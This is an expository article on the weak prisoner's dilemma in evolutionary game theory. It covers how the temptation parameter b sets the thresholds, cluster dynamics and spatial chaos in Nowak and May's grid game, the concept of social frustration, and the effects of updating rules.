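In a single well-mixed population whose members copy accurately, defectors still take over as they do in the strict game, only more slowly. The tie matters more when mutations or mistakes keep bringing cooperators back, because selection against cooperators is so weak once they are rare.

Suppose defectors turn into cooperators at a small rate μ. This adds μ(1 − x) to the right-hand side of the replicator equation. The share of cooperators then settles where gains and losses balance, at √(μ/(b − 1)) in the weak game and μ/0.5 in the rescaled donation game. With b = 1.5 and μ = 0.0001, these shares are 1.4% and 0.02%.

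The gap can be far wider if players choose for themselves instead of copying others. Szabó and Fáth describe a rule under which players usually pick the better reply to the current population but sometimes make mistakes, more often when the noise K is high or the payoff difference is small. With four games per player and K = 0.1, their equation gives about two cooperators in a billion for the donation game. For the weak game with b = 1.5, it gives 11% cooperators, and still 2% when K is cut to 0.01. Mistakes stay common in the weak game because a player who cooperates when hardly anyone else does loses almost nothing.

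Cooperators can even survive without mutations or mistakes if the players belong to two separate groups, such as buyers who meet only sellers. Let x be the share of cooperators among buyers and y the share among sellers. The replicator equations for the two groups are

dx/dt = −(b − 1)x(1 − x)y and dy/dt = −(b − 1)y(1 − y)x.

The share of defectors therefore grows at the same percentage rate, (b − 1)xy, in both groups. If 20% of buyers and 60% of sellers defect initially, the sellers' share remains three times the buyers'. When practically all sellers defect, only a third of buyers do. The other two-thirds keep cooperating because buyers who meet only defectors earn 0 whether they cooperate or defect. With b = 1.5, the sellers then average 1 per game, the same as under mutual cooperation, and the buyers get nothing. In the strict prisoner's dilemma, both groups end up defecting.

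Laraki and Mertikopoulos show that weakly dominated strategies do die out if players respond to payoff differences accumulated over a long enough past. Under their rule, buyers would keep moving towards defection even when almost no cooperating sellers were left to exploit.

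## What "social frustration" means and how the matrix keeps it

In the weak prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a defector gains nothing, but what is good for one player still conflicts with what is good for both. Xiong, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Coevolution of relationship and interaction in cooperative dynamical multiplex networks*, adopt the weak matrix for simplicity, "but keeping the essence of the social frustration", and cite Nowak and May. They don't define social frustration or prove that the matrix keeps it. They presumably mean the tension between individual and collective interests, which is how their introduction describes social dilemmas. May's own defence of the matrix, that it keeps the essentials of the prisoner's dilemma, is just as informal.

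### One defection from mutual cooperation

The conflict can be measured by how payoffs change when one player defects from mutual cooperation, where each player gets 1. The defector's payoff rises by b − 1, the partner's falls by 1, and the pair's total falls by 2 − b.

| b | Defector gains | Partner loses | Pair loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |

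As b rises, defecting becomes more tempting but reduces the pair's combined payoff by less. Xiong and colleagues let b range from 1 to 2 inclusive, although the defector gains nothing at b = 1 and the pair loses nothing at b = 2.

*Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games* (2023) describes the single parameter as representing "dilemma extent". That is reasonable if "extent" means the strength of the temptation, but the harm done by the first defection shrinks as the parameter rises. The paper describes the donation game as better suited to be a one-parameter dilemma. In that game, a stronger temptation doesn't reduce the harm. With R = 1 and P = 0, the first defection always lowers the pair's total payoff by exactly 1. If greed and fear are both 0.5, for example, the defector gains 0.5 and the partner loses 1.5.

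If the partner then defects too, the pair's total falls from b to 0. The two defections together always lower the total by 2, and b determines how much of that loss comes from each defection. At b = 1.9, the first lowers the total by 0.1 and the second by 1.9. The second defector gains nothing, because P equals S.

Whether the weak game counts as a social dilemma depends on the definition. Szabó and Fáth use the term for games with a single equilibrium that is not Pareto efficient, meaning another outcome would make at least one player better off and nobody worse off. The weak game doesn't fit this definition, because (C, D) and (D, C) are also equilibria and both are Pareto efficient, since any other outcome would give the defector less than b. It does fit a definition based on total payoff. In every equilibrium, including those in which players randomise, at least one player is certain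 to defect, so the pair can expect at most b in total, less than the 2 they get from mutual cooperation.

### Total payoff on a network

On a network, the total payoff is the sum over all links between players. A link between two cooperators contributes 2, a link between a cooperator and a defector contributes b, and a link between two defectors contributes nothing. If b is below 2, a link contributes the most when both players cooperate, so universal cooperation gives the highest total on any network.

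Above b = 2, mixed links, which join a cooperator to a defector, have the highest total payoff. On a square grid where each player has four neighbours, a checkerboard of cooperators and defectors makes every link mixed. In general, universal cooperation maximises total income if 2R > T + S, and otherwise the checkerboard does (Szabó and Borsos, 2015, *Evolutionary potential games on lattices*). A 10 × 10 grid with wrapped edges has 200 links, so universal cooperation yields 400 for any b, while the checkerboard yields 300 at b = 1.5 and 600 at b = 3.

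A network also changes how much harm one defection does, because the harm depends on the neighbours. Suppose a player has four neighbours, n of whom cooperate. By switching from cooperation to defection, the player gains n(b − 1). Each cooperating neighbour loses 1 and each defecting neighbour loses b, since it can no longer exploit this player. The total for the whole network therefore falls by

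n(2 − b) + (4 − n)b.

At b = 1.9, a player with four cooperating neighbours gains 3.6 by defecting and reduces the total payoff by only 0.4. With one cooperating neighbour, the player gains 0.9 and reduces the total by 5.8. Defection does the most harm where the defector gains least, because a cooperator among defectors provides most of what its neighbours earn.

### Frustration in physics

Physicists use "frustration" for a different kind of conflict. *Spin Glasses* (2025) defines it as the inability to satisfy all the interactions in a system at once. The usual example is a triangle of three atoms, each with a magnetic spin that points up or down. Each pair has lower energy when its spins are opposite, but once two spins are opposite, the third must match one of them. Several arrangements therefore tie for the lowest energy, which physicists call degeneracy.

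The same thing can happen in the snowdrift game, where it pays to do the opposite of the other player. *Role-separating ordering in social dilemmas controlled by topological frustration* (2017) studies what happens when the network prevents some pairs of neighbors from making opposite choices. The square lattice has no such frustration, because all neighbors can make opposite choices in a checkerboard pattern. On a triangular lattice, at least one link in every triangle must join two players who make the same choice. Szabó and Borsos trace this frustration to loops with an odd number of links and expect it to be unavoidable in social networks, which contain both odd and even loops.

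Frustration can also arise without odd loops if some links favour matching and others favour differing. According to *Spin Glasses*, all the links in a square of four spins can be satisfied at once if and only if an even number of them favour differing. If three links favour matching and one favours differing, satisfying the first three makes all four spins equal, which violates the fourth link.

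Nowak and Sigmund report that Andreas Herz found frustration in some spatial games in 1994. He classified two-player, two-strategy games by their payoffs. When played on a grid, some of these games climb steadily uphill in an abstract fitness landscape, while others get stuck because of frustration. Each player keeps its strategy if its total score is above a threshold and switches if it is below, rather than copying others, so it can be dissatisfied even when its neighbours are doing worse. Herz's result concerns this learning rule as well as the payoffs, so it doesn't show that the weak prisoner's dilemma is frustrated when players copy the highest scorer.

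### One function for everyone's incentives

A physical system usually minimises a single function, its energy, whereas in a game each player usually maximises a separate payoff function. Szabó and Fáth describe an exception, the potential game, which has a single function called the potential. When one player alone changes strategy, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. A player who gains 0.5 by switching raises the potential by 0.5, however the switch affects the other players' payoffs.

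Every symmetric game with two players and two strategies has a potential, according to Szabó and Borsos. For the weak game, we can work it out by starting at (D, D), with the potential set to 0, and switching one player at a time. If one player switches to cooperation, their payoff stays at 0, so (C, D) and (D, C) also have a potential of 0. If the remaining defector then switches, their payoff falls from b to 1, so (C, C) has a potential of −(b − 1).

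On a network, the potential is the sum over all links:

U = −(b − 1) × (number of linked pairs who both cooperate).

A cooperator with n cooperating neighbours gains n(b − 1) by defecting. The switch removes n cooperating pairs, so U rises by the same amount.

The potential and the total payoff treat the same links in opposite ways. Below b = 2, a cooperating pair is the most valuable kind of link for the group, but it is the only kind that lowers the potential. On the 10 × 10 grid with b = 1.5, the two compare as follows:

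| Arrangement | Total payoff | Potential U |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | 400 | −100 |
| Checkerboard | 300 | 0 |
| Everyone defects | 0 | 0 |

Szabó and Borsos define a social dilemma through a comparison of this kind, between selfish players and "fraternal" ones, who share each pair's earnings equally. In the weak game, each fraternal player gets 1 from mutual cooperation, b/2 when only one player defects, and 0 from mutual defection. When b is below 2, fraternal players prefer mutual cooperation, the only outcome that does not maximise the selfish players' potential. They prefer (C, D) or (D, C) when b is above 2, and both of these maximise the potential, as does (D, D). So once b exceeds 2, neither selfish player has a reason to leave the pair's best outcome.

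In the weak game, "social frustration" means that one arrangement can satisfy every selfish player's incentives and another can serve the group's interests on every link, but no arrangement does both. Universal defection gives every link the highest potential, while universal cooperation gives every link the highest total payoff when b is below 2. In a frustrated magnet, by contrast, the conflict is within a single function, because no arrangement gives every link its lowest energy.

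Translating the game into a model of a magnet complicates this distinction. In the Ising model, each spin responds to its neighbours through a coupling J and to an outside magnetic field h. Szabó and Borsos let "up" stand for defection and "down" for cooperation, and show that a game with R = 1 and P = 0 corresponds to

J = (1 − T − S)/4 and h/z = (T − 1 − S)/4,

where z is the number of neighbours. For the weak game, J is −(b − 1)/4 and h/z is (b − 1)/4. The negative coupling favours differing from one's neighbours, so a physicist who considered J alone would call the game frustrated on a triangle. But the field favours defection, and for a player whose neighbours all defect the two influences cancel exactly. Such a player is indifferent, which is the tie between P and S in another form. In the donation game J is 0, because defecting gains the same amount whatever the neighbours do.

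### Seven tied arrangements on a ring of four

The potential is 0, its highest value, whenever no two cooperators are neighbours. All these arrangements are equilibria, because an isolated cooperator earns nothing whether it cooperates or defects, and a defector cannot gain by cooperating. An arrangement with two neighbouring cooperators is never an equilibrium, since either could gain by defecting.

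Four players on a ring, each playing their two neighbors, have 16 possible arrangements of cooperators and defectors. The table groups these arrangements by the positions of the cooperators and gives the values for b = 1.5.

| Cooperators | Number of arrangements | Total payoff | Potential U |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Two, opposite each other | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Two, side by side | 4 | 5 | −0.5 |
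| Three | 4 | 7 | −1 |
| Four | 1 | 8 | −2 |

The seven arrangements with no neighbouring cooperators are DDDD, CDDD, DCDD, DDCD, DDDC, CDCD and DCDC. They rank equally on individual incentives, although their total payoffs range from 0 to 6.

The number of ties grows quickly with the size of the network. On the 10 × 10 grid, no two of the 50 black squares of the checkerboard are next to each other, so the cooperators can occupy any selection of them. That alone gives 2⁵⁰ tied arrangements, or more than a thousand trillion.

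These ties can affect how much players cooperate. Under the logit rule, players take turns to pick the better reply to their neighbours but sometimes make mistakes. Szabó and Borsos show that the long-run probability of an arrangement is then proportional to exp(U/K), where K is the noise level. As K approaches 0, the seven arrangements on the ring become equally likely. Together they contain eight cooperators among 28 places, so about 29% of players cooperate on average. This share is the same for every b above 1, because b affects only arrangements whose probability approaches 0.

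If players instead copy the highest scorer, DDDD is the only tied arrangement that survives. In the other six, each cooperator earns 0 while the defectors beside it earn b or 2b, so every cooperator switches in the next round. The potential measures what a player would gain by changing strategy, whereas copying depends on who earns more. The blocks of cooperators that persist on Nowak and May's grid have a low potential, and every member could gain by defecting.

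The seven-way tie on the ring comes from P = S, not from frustration in the physicists' sense. A ring of four has no odd loops, and each of the seven arrangements gives every link its highest possible potential. Having P = S puts the weak game between the strict prisoner's dilemma, where defection everywhere has the highest potential, and the snowdrift game, where the checkerboard has the highest potential on a square grid.

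Raising P slightly above S removes the tie. With P = 0.01, an isolated cooperator on the ring gives up 0.01 in each of its two games, so one cooperator lowers the potential by 0.02 and two opposite cooperators lower it by 0.04. DDDD alone now has the highest potential. Under the logit rule, this difference matters much only if the noise K is small. At b = 1.5, raising P to 0.01 reduces the average share of cooperators from 29% to 27% if K is 0.1, but to 2% if K is 0.005.

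Raising S instead gives the snowdrift game, where the shape of the network matters. The table shows how many arrangements have the highest potential when P is slightly above or below S.

| Network | P slightly above S | P = S | S slightly above P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of four | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Triangle | 1 | 4 | 3 |

With S above P, the two best arrangements on the ring are CDCD and DCDC, in which every link is mixed. On the triangle, the best arrangements have one cooperator and two defectors, so one link always joins two defectors, although a mixed link would have a higher potential. Of the six cases, only the triangle with S above P is frustrated when each link is judged by its full potential.

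## How b decides who wins along a border between cooperators and defectors

In Nowak and May's grid game, each player copies the highest scorer among its eight neighbours and itself. All players update at the same time, so nobody reacts to a neighbour's new strategy until the next round.

In the 1992 paper, each player also plays against itself. May considers this reasonable if the players are organised groups holding territory. *Dynamic fractals in spatial evolutionary games* (Kolotev, Malyutin and colleagues, 2017) likewise treats self-play as interactions within a group. Self-play gives every cooperator one extra point and defectors nothing, which considerably changes the effect of a given b.

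### The values of b that matter

Because cooperators' scores are whole numbers and defectors' scores are multiples of b, the outcome can change only where a cooperator's score n equals a defector's score mb, at b = n/m. Without self-play, n and m go up to 8, which allows ten such fractions between 1 and 2:

8/7, 7/6, 6/5, 5/4, 4/3, 7/5, 3/2, 8/5, 5/3 and 7/4.

Nowak also lists 9/5, but that threshold applies only with self-play, where a cooperator surrounded by cooperators scores 9. Without self-play, a cooperator would need nine cooperating neighbours to reach that score. Self-play adds the thresholds 9/8, 9/7 and 9/5, for a total of 13.

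Changing b between two adjacent thresholds has no effect. As Kolotev and colleagues point out, the same starting grid then goes through exactly the same sequence of patterns. In the simulations without self-play in Segovia-Martin's *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games* (2026), the average share of cooperators is the same to the last printed digit at b = 1.80, 1.85, 1.90 and 1.95. This also confirms that 9/5 is not a threshold in the version without self-play.

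If b is exactly on a threshold, the outcome can depend on how the model breaks ties. In Segovia-Martin's model, players keep their strategy unless a neighbour scored strictly more, while *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner’s Dilemma* picks at random among the highest scorers. Round values of b are therefore a poor choice. Of the 21 values from 1.00 to 2.00 in steps of 0.05, eight produce ties. At b = 1.40, which is 7/5, cooperators average 82%, compared with 87% at 1.35 and 88% at 1.45.

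### Edges and corners

Two contests largely decide whether a large cluster grows. The first is along a straight border. Without self-play, a cooperator there scores 5 and the defector opposite scores 3b, so cooperators advance when 5 > 3b, or b < 5/3. Above 5/3 the border stops moving. Defectors cannot push it back, because each border cooperator has a neighbour behind it that scores 8, and 3b exceeds 8 only when b is above 8/3.

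The second contest is at the corner of a large square of defectors surrounded by cooperators. The corner defector has five cooperating neighbours and scores 5b. Those neighbours score 5 to 7, but each is next to a cooperator further out that scores 8. They switch to defection if 5b > 8, so defectors advance at corners when b is above 8/5.

When b is between 8/5 and 5/3, a square of defectors grows at its corners but shrinks along its sides. Nowak calls this the corner-and-line condition and attributes the game's chaotic patterns to it.

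Self-play raises the cooperators' scores from 5 to 6 on the edge and from 8 to 9 beyond the corner. The conditions become 6 > 3b and 5b > 9, so both sides can grow when b is between 1.8 and 2. The table shows the results with and without self-play at two values of b.

| Version | Edge: cooperator against defector | Corner: defector against best cooperator | Who can grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-play, b = 1.65 | 5 against 4.95 | 8.25 against 8 | both |
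| No self-play, b = 1.9 | 5 against 5.7 | 9.5 against 8 | defectors only |
| Self-play, b = 1.65 | 6 against 4.95 | 8.25 against 9 | cooperators only |
| Self-play, b = 1.9 | 6 against 5.7 | 9.5 against 9 | both |

The same kinds of pattern appear with or without self-play, but at different values of b, so May's statement that the results hold either way is true only of the kinds of pattern. Anyone comparing two papers at the same b has to check whether each one includes self-play.

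With self-play, the edge limit is 2 because a border cooperator collects from six cooperators, counting itself, while the defector opposite collects from three. The condition on taking turns also gives a bound of 2, but this is a coincidence. Without self-play the edge limit is 5/3, and if players have only four neighbours, it is 3 without self-play and 4 with it.

### What happens to small clusters

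A lone defector among cooperators scores 8b. Without self-play, its neighbours score 7 and the cooperators beyond them 8, so all eight neighbours become defectors for any b above 1. In the resulting block of nine defectors, the corners score 5b, the middles of the sides 3b and the centre 0. The highest-scoring cooperator next to the middle of a side scores 6, and the highest-scoring one next to a corner scores 7.

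If 5b is below 6, the sides and corners all switch back to cooperating and the original defector is alone again. If 5b is between 6 and 7, only the corners switch back, leaving a cross of five defectors that shrinks to one in the next round. If 5b is between 7 and 8, the block of nine stays as it is, and if 5b is above 8, it grows to 25. The same steps with self-play give the second column of this table.

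| Fate of a lone defector | No self-play | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Stays alone | never | b < 9/8 |
| Alternates between 1 and 9 cells | 1 < b < 6/5 | 9/8 < b < 7/5 |
| Cycles through 1, 9 and 5 cells | 6/5 < b < 7/5 | 7/5 < b < 8/5 |
| Becomes a fixed block of 9 | 7/5 < b < 8/5 | 8/5 < b < 9/5 |
| Keeps growing | b > 8/5 | b > 9/5 |

A lone cooperator disappears in one round, so cooperators have to start in groups. Without self-play, a 2 × 2 block of cooperators grows to 16 cells and then to 36 if b is below 3/2, and disappears at once if b is above 3/2.

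A 3 × 3 block of cooperators also grows into larger squares when b is below 3/2. When b is between 3/2 and 5/3, it grows along its sides but not diagonally. The cooperator in the middle of each side scores 5, more than the 3b of the best-placed defector, but a corner cooperator scores 3, less than the 2b of the defectors next to it. The block therefore gains 12 cells in the first round, every cell of the surrounding 5 × 5 square except the four corners. When b is between 5/3 and 8/3, the block stays the same size, and above 8/3 it disappears in two rounds.

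With self-play, these limits on growth all move to b = 2. May writes that large clusters of cooperators do not grow above that value, while Kolotev and colleagues write that they shrink. May's wording is more accurate for an isolated rectangular cluster, because the cooperators just behind its edge score 9, which keeps the edge cooperating until b reaches 3.

Some clusters also move. Nowak describes a "walker" of ten cooperators that crosses a field of defectors when b is between 3/2 and 5/3 and players don't play against themselves. A single walker has little effect, but two that collide can make cooperators spread in all directions.

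### How cooperation falls as b rises

Segovia-Martin simulated the combined effect of these local contests on a 100 × 100 grid with wrapped edges, eight neighbours and no self-play. Each player started as a cooperator with probability one half. Segovia-Martin ran the simulation 1,000 times for each value of b and recorded the share of cooperators at step 99. The table lists the average shares beside the patterns that Nowak describes on a grid of the same size. Values of b that produce ties are left out, so two ranges have no average.

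| Range of b | Average share of cooperators | Pattern described by Nowak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8/7 | 94% | fixed lines of defectors; single defectors that flicker |
| 8/7 to 7/6 | 88% | lines with flickering ends |
| 7/6 to 6/5 | – | – |
| 6/5 to 5/4 | – | lines begin to connect |
| 5/4 to 4/3 | 90% | – |
| 4/3 to 7/5 | 87% | a pulsating network, one to three cells thick |
| 7/5 to 3/2 | 88% | – |
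| 3/2 to 8/5 | 88% | an irregular, fixed network of defectors |
| 8/5 to 5/3 | 21% | clusters of cooperators that grow, collide and break up |
| 5/3 to 7/4 | 0.02% | a few fixed clusters of cooperators |
| 7/4 to 2 | 0.005% | – |

The initial share of cooperators may differ, since Nowak's text gives it as half, while his figure caption gives it as 10% except at b = 1.70.

Up to 8/5, b changes the shape and movement of the defectors' territory but has little effect on the share of players who cooperate, which even rises slightly at some thresholds. A defector in the middle of a line one cell wide has six cooperating neighbours and scores 6b, while the cooperators one row back from the line score 8. The line therefore stays still until b reaches 8/6, or 4/3. Above that, it widens to three cells. Its outer defectors score only 3b while their cooperating neighbours score 5, so they switch back,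 which produces the pulsation. The defector at the end of a line has seven cooperating neighbours, so the ends start to spread at 8/7. These lines also explain why cooperation stays below 100% even when b is close to 1.

Almost all of the fall in cooperation happens in two steps, at b = 8/5 and b = 5/3, the limits of the corner and edge conditions. Joining Segovia-Martin's points with a line makes the fall look more gradual, because one of the points is the tie at b = 1.60, where the average is 43%.

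Between the two steps, the cooperators' share averages 21% but varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Nowak puts the long-run share in this range at about 30%. If cooperators died out in three runs out of ten and reached 30% in the others, the average would be 21% and the standard deviation 14 points, so early extinction is a likely explanation. Clusters that were still spreading at step 99 would also lower the average.

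Segovia-Martin argues that the collapse near 5/3 is "kinetic rather than critical". On this account, just below 5/3, 3 × 3 and larger blocks can still grow, but the looser clusters that did most of the spreading at lower b no longer can. This fits the first step, which comes at the value of b where defectors begin to win at corners. It fits the second less well, because the share drops from 21% to 0.02% exactly where the blocks themselves stop growing.

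Under this copying rule, 5 − 3b is the cooperator's margin of victory. A block's edge advances one cell per round whether that margin is 0.17, as at b = 1.61, or 0.02, as at b = 1.66, so the paper is wrong to also treat 5 − 3b as the edge's speed. The paper's results at b = 1.65 and b = 1.66 are identical.

Above 5/3, the only cooperators left are in filled rectangles at least three cells wide, which Segovia-Martin calls topological traps. Just above 5/3, runs average 0.23 of these rectangles, so at least three-quarters of runs end with no cooperators. About 77% of the surviving clusters are 3 × 3 blocks, and most of the others are 3 × 4. Nothing can dislodge them, but they are rare because a random start seldom produces one without stray cooperators nearby that spoil it. A stray cooperator raises the scores of the defectors it touches, which can destroy an unfinished block.

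The same simulations on a random network show that the results depend heavily on flat edges. Every player still has eight neighbours, so the possible scores and the thresholds are the same, but a player's neighbours are rarely neighbours of each other. Cooperation falls at much lower values of b, from 92% at b = 1.10 to 64% at 1.15, 43% at 1.30, 19% at 1.45 and 0.3% at 1.55. Most of the clusters that survive at high b are stars, in which one cooperator's eight neighbours all cooperate too. The central cooperator scores 8, and its neighbours keep copying it because a defector next to only one cooperator scores just b.

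### Growth from a single defector

With self-play, Nowak and May found the patterns that made the model famous at values of b between 1.8 and 2. In 1992 they used b = 1.85 and a random start with 90% cooperators, settings that *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner’s Dilemma* reproduces. Clusters of cooperators and clusters of defectors keep expanding, colliding and fragmenting, but the overall share of cooperators stays close to 0.318. May reports the same share for almost all starting proportions and arrangements.

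In another experiment, Nowak and May placed one defector at the centre of a 99 × 99 field of cooperators. Defection spreads to a 3 × 3 and then a 5 × 5 block, after which the corners keep advancing while the sides retreat. The rules are the same in all directions, so the pattern stays symmetric. May compares the results to lace doilies, rose windows and Persian carpets. On a field without boundaries, the outline returns to a square in every generation whose number is a power of 2.

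May uses this regularity to estimate the share of cooperators. Suppose the outline is a square of width 2t + 1 at generation t. After i more steps, with i between 0 and t, the width is 2t + 1 + 2i, and cooperators hold roughly

4(2i)(2t + 1 − 2i)

cells inside it. Dividing by the area and writing s for i/t gives, for large t, a share of 4s(1 − s)/(1 + s)². This starts at 0, reaches one half at s = 1/3 and returns to 0 at s = 1, when the outline is square again. Averaging over the whole interval gives

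4∫₀¹ s(1 − s)/(1 + s)² ds = 12 ln 2 − 8 ≈ 0.318.

The estimate is crude, since some cooperators remain inside the square even at its low points. May says that it fits the symmetric patterns better than expected, and that he and Nowak do not know why it also works for the irregular ones. Still, it agrees well with simulations. Kolotev and colleagues ran 25 random starts for each b on grids of up to 100 × 100. The share of cooperators was between 0.7 and 0.9 below b = 1.8, then dropped sharply to a level that matches 12 ln 2 − 8. Without self-play, the corresponding range of b is 8/5 to 5/3, and Nowak gives the share as about 0.30.

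Varying b within this range therefore does not change the amount of cooperation either. In the self-play version, b = 1.81 and b = 1.99 give the same rules and the same average level of cooperation.

*Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games* tests whether the patterns are chaotic in the strict sense, meaning sensitive to tiny changes. It runs two copies of a grid that start with one cell different and counts the cells that differ later, adjusting for the number expected between two unrelated patterns. With self-play and b between 1.8 and 2, the copies end up almost as different as unrelated patterns. At other values of b, the difference stays at or near zero. When the copies diverge, they get about 63% of the way to full divergence in roughly 0.56L rounds on a grid L cells wide. The chaos makes individual cells unpredictable, but both copies keep the same share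 of cooperators on average.

On a finite grid, even these patterns must eventually repeat, because the number of possible arrangements is finite. Nowak notes that on a 100 × 100 grid this could take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

The corner and edge conditions show where both strategies can expand, but they do not prove that chaos follows. *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (2026) explains that a proof is hard to get because the usual method tracks how a very small disturbance grows under a smooth rule, and picking the highest scorer is not a smooth rule. The paper also reports cases in which sufficiently large disturbances sustain chaos even though very small ones die out.

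Researchers disagree about Nowak and May's claim that the patterns are fractal. A fractal has similar structure at many scales. The *Hamming distance* paper finds that a 99 × 99 pattern can look fractal, but that the clusters on a 999 × 999 grid are all similar in size. It measures the dimension of the boundary between cooperators and defectors as 2, the dimension of a filled area. Kolotev and colleagues get values that approach 2 on larger grids and call the boundary a random fractal that fills the plane.

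The measurements agree, and they better fit the simpler description, in which clusters have a typical size. A grid with four times the area then has four times as many clusters and four times as much boundary, which gives a dimension of 2 without any structure at larger scales. Kolotev and colleagues also find that the boundary's length grows with the area of the grid at every b they tried, including values where the pattern hardly moves, so a dimension of 2 does not show that b is in the chaotic range.

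### Four neighbours and the starting share

If players have only the four neighbours that share a side with them, a cooperator can score 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and a defector can score 0, b, 2b, 3b or 4b. Between b = 1 and b = 2, the ranking of these scores therefore changes only at 4/3 and 3/2. Schweitzer and colleagues compared scores at the border to derive what happens on either side of each threshold, which confirmed the ranges Nowak and May had found by simulation.

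- Below 4/3, a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours scores more than a defector with three (4 > 3b). Defectors cannot break into the cooperators' territory, and cooperators form large domains and a majority.
- Between 4/3 and 3/2, defectors with three cooperating neighbours can advance and split these domains. Cooperators can still take cells from defectors with one or two cooperating neighbours, because 3 > 2b. The result is spatial chaos with cooperators in the minority.
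- Between 3/2 and 2, cooperators can take over only defectors with a single cooperating neighbour. Schweitzer and colleagues classify this as survival in small clusters.

The defectors that break through are those at the tip of a line, which touch three cooperators. A defector at the corner of a square of defectors touches only two and cannot beat a score of 4 unless b is above 2, so corners do not cause the chaos here.

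Schweitzer and colleagues simulated the "small clusters" outcome with P above S, where a block of nine cooperators grows to 13 and stops. That description doesn't quite fit the weak game, where P = S and the same block keeps extending along its sides, because a corner cooperator's payoff of 2 exceeds the b earned by the defector next to it. Nowak describes these clusters as expanding horizontally and vertically into a rectangular "railway" network.

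Yang, Rong and Wang (2015), in *Cooperation percolation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, asked how many cooperators a grid must start with for one connected cluster of them to span it. Physicists call the appearance of such a cluster percolation. They ran between 1,000 and 20,000 simulations for each grid size, up to 1,600 × 1,600 cells. Players copied the best of their four neighbours, as in Nowak and May's game, but one at a time in random order. The results change at the same thresholds.

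| Range of b | Outcome in Schweitzer and colleagues | Starting share needed for a giant cluster in Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4/3 | large domains of cooperators | 75.5% |
| 4/3 to 3/2 | spatial chaos | 100% |
| 3/2 to 2 | small clusters of cooperators | 95.5% |

A giant cluster of cooperators is hardest to form when b is in the middle of its range, because a single defector there can spread into a net that covers the grid and cuts the cooperators into small groups. When b is between 3/2 and 2, a large connected cluster survives if fewer than about one player in 22 defects at the start.

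The table also shows why a single figure for "cooperation at a given b" can mislead outside the chaotic range. At b = 1.7, a giant cluster forms when 98% of players start as cooperators but not when half do. Even below 4/3, a majority of cooperators does not guarantee a giant cluster, because Yang and colleagues find that more than half the players already cooperate at the point where one first appears. In their simulations, one defector is enough to eliminate every cooperator when b is above 2.

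## How noise, timing and the copying rule change the effect of b

The thresholds at 8/5 and 5/3 apply when every player copies the highest scorer and all players update at once. With a different copying rule or different timing, the same b can lead to a different outcome. At b = 1.85 with self-play, cooperators occupy about a third of the grid under Nowak and May's rules, but they die out if players update one at a time.

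### One player at a time

Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), repeated Nowak and May's experiment with one defector in the middle of a 99 × 99 grid of cooperators. When all players updated together, they got the same symmetrical pattern as Nowak and May. They then let at most one player update at a time. Each player still copied the highest scorer among its neighbours and itself, and updated once per generation on average. Within about a hundred generations, every player was defecting. They report that this happened whenever the starting grid contained at least one defector.

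The paper doesn't give its value of b, but the pattern it reproduces appears only with self-play and b between 1.8 and 2. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) made the same comparison at b = 1.85 in *Robustness and fragility* and also found that cooperators disappeared.

A straight border shows why. With self-play and eight neighbours, a border cooperator scores 6 and the defector opposite scores 3b, or 5.55 at b = 1.85. If all the border defectors switch together, the new border is also straight and the cooperators keep advancing. If only one switches, the defectors on either side of it each touch four cooperators and score 4b, or 7.4, while the cooperators around them score at most 7. Those defectors therefore keep defecting, and the new cooperator copies one of them at its next update.

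The cooperators' advance continues only if 4b < 7, so the limit on b falls from 2 to 7/4. Without self-play, the condition is 4b < 6 and the limit falls from 5/3 to 3/2. Timing does not affect the corners of a large square of defectors, where defectors win if b is above 9/5 with self-play. Between 9/5 and 2, defectors therefore still advance at the corners, but cooperators no longer offset this by advancing along the sides.

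Huberman and Glance argued that synchronous updating requires a global clock, which social systems seldom have. People and organisms act at different times, often on information that is late or wrong. They accepted that seasons can synchronise reproduction, but objected to treating patterns on a synchronous grid as evidence about living systems in general. They also let players update separately using out-of-date scores. Longer delays led to more cooperation, so timing can matter even without a global clock.

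Grilo and Correia (2007), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Dynamics and the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, reply that updating one player at a time is just as artificial as updating everyone at once. Real interactions take time, so several can be under way before the result of any is known. They prefer a rule in which each player updates with probability α in each round. Setting α to 1 gives synchronous updating, and a very small α comes close to updating one player at a time.

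At b = 1.85, cooperators die out when only about 15% of players are out of sync, according to a 1996 result by Mukherji and colleagues that *Robustness and fragility* cites. The cooperators' share also falls, from about 32% to 15%, if players pick a strategy at random 4% of the time. At 5%, it falls to about 3%, and most of those cooperators are there only because of the random choices.

Cooperation is much less fragile at lower values of b. *Robustness and fragility* describes a simulation at b = 1.3 without self-play, in which players update one at a time and choose at random 5% of the time. More than half of the players cooperate in the long run, even though the payoff for mutual defection is 0.1 instead of 0.

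The number of neighbours also matters. In Yang and colleagues' percolation simulations, players updated one at a time, each copying the best of its four neighbours, yet large clusters of cooperators survived up to b = 2 if few players defected at the start. Huberman and Glance's result therefore holds for eight neighbours and a high b, but not for one-at-a-time updating in general.

### Copying in proportion to the score

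Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 by testing a family of copying rules under both kinds of timing. In these rules, a cell's next strategy is a weighted lottery among the cell's current player and its neighbours. A player with score A has weight Aᵐ, so the probability that the cell will hold a cooperator is

(sum of Aᵐ over the cooperators) / (sum of Aᵐ over everyone in the neighbourhood).

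If m is 0, scores have no effect and strategies spread by chance. If m is 1, a player with twice the score is twice as likely to win the cell. As m grows without limit, the rule approaches Nowak and May's original, in which the highest scorer always wins.

In this example, cooperators and defectors meet along a straight border, each player has eight neighbours and does not play itself, and b = 1.5. A defector on the border has three cooperating neighbours, who score 5 each. It also counts itself and the two defectors beside it, who score 4.5 each, and the three defectors behind it, who score 0. The table gives the chance that players on each side of the border switch strategy.

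| m | Border defector becomes a cooperator | Border cooperator becomes a defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 53% | 26% |
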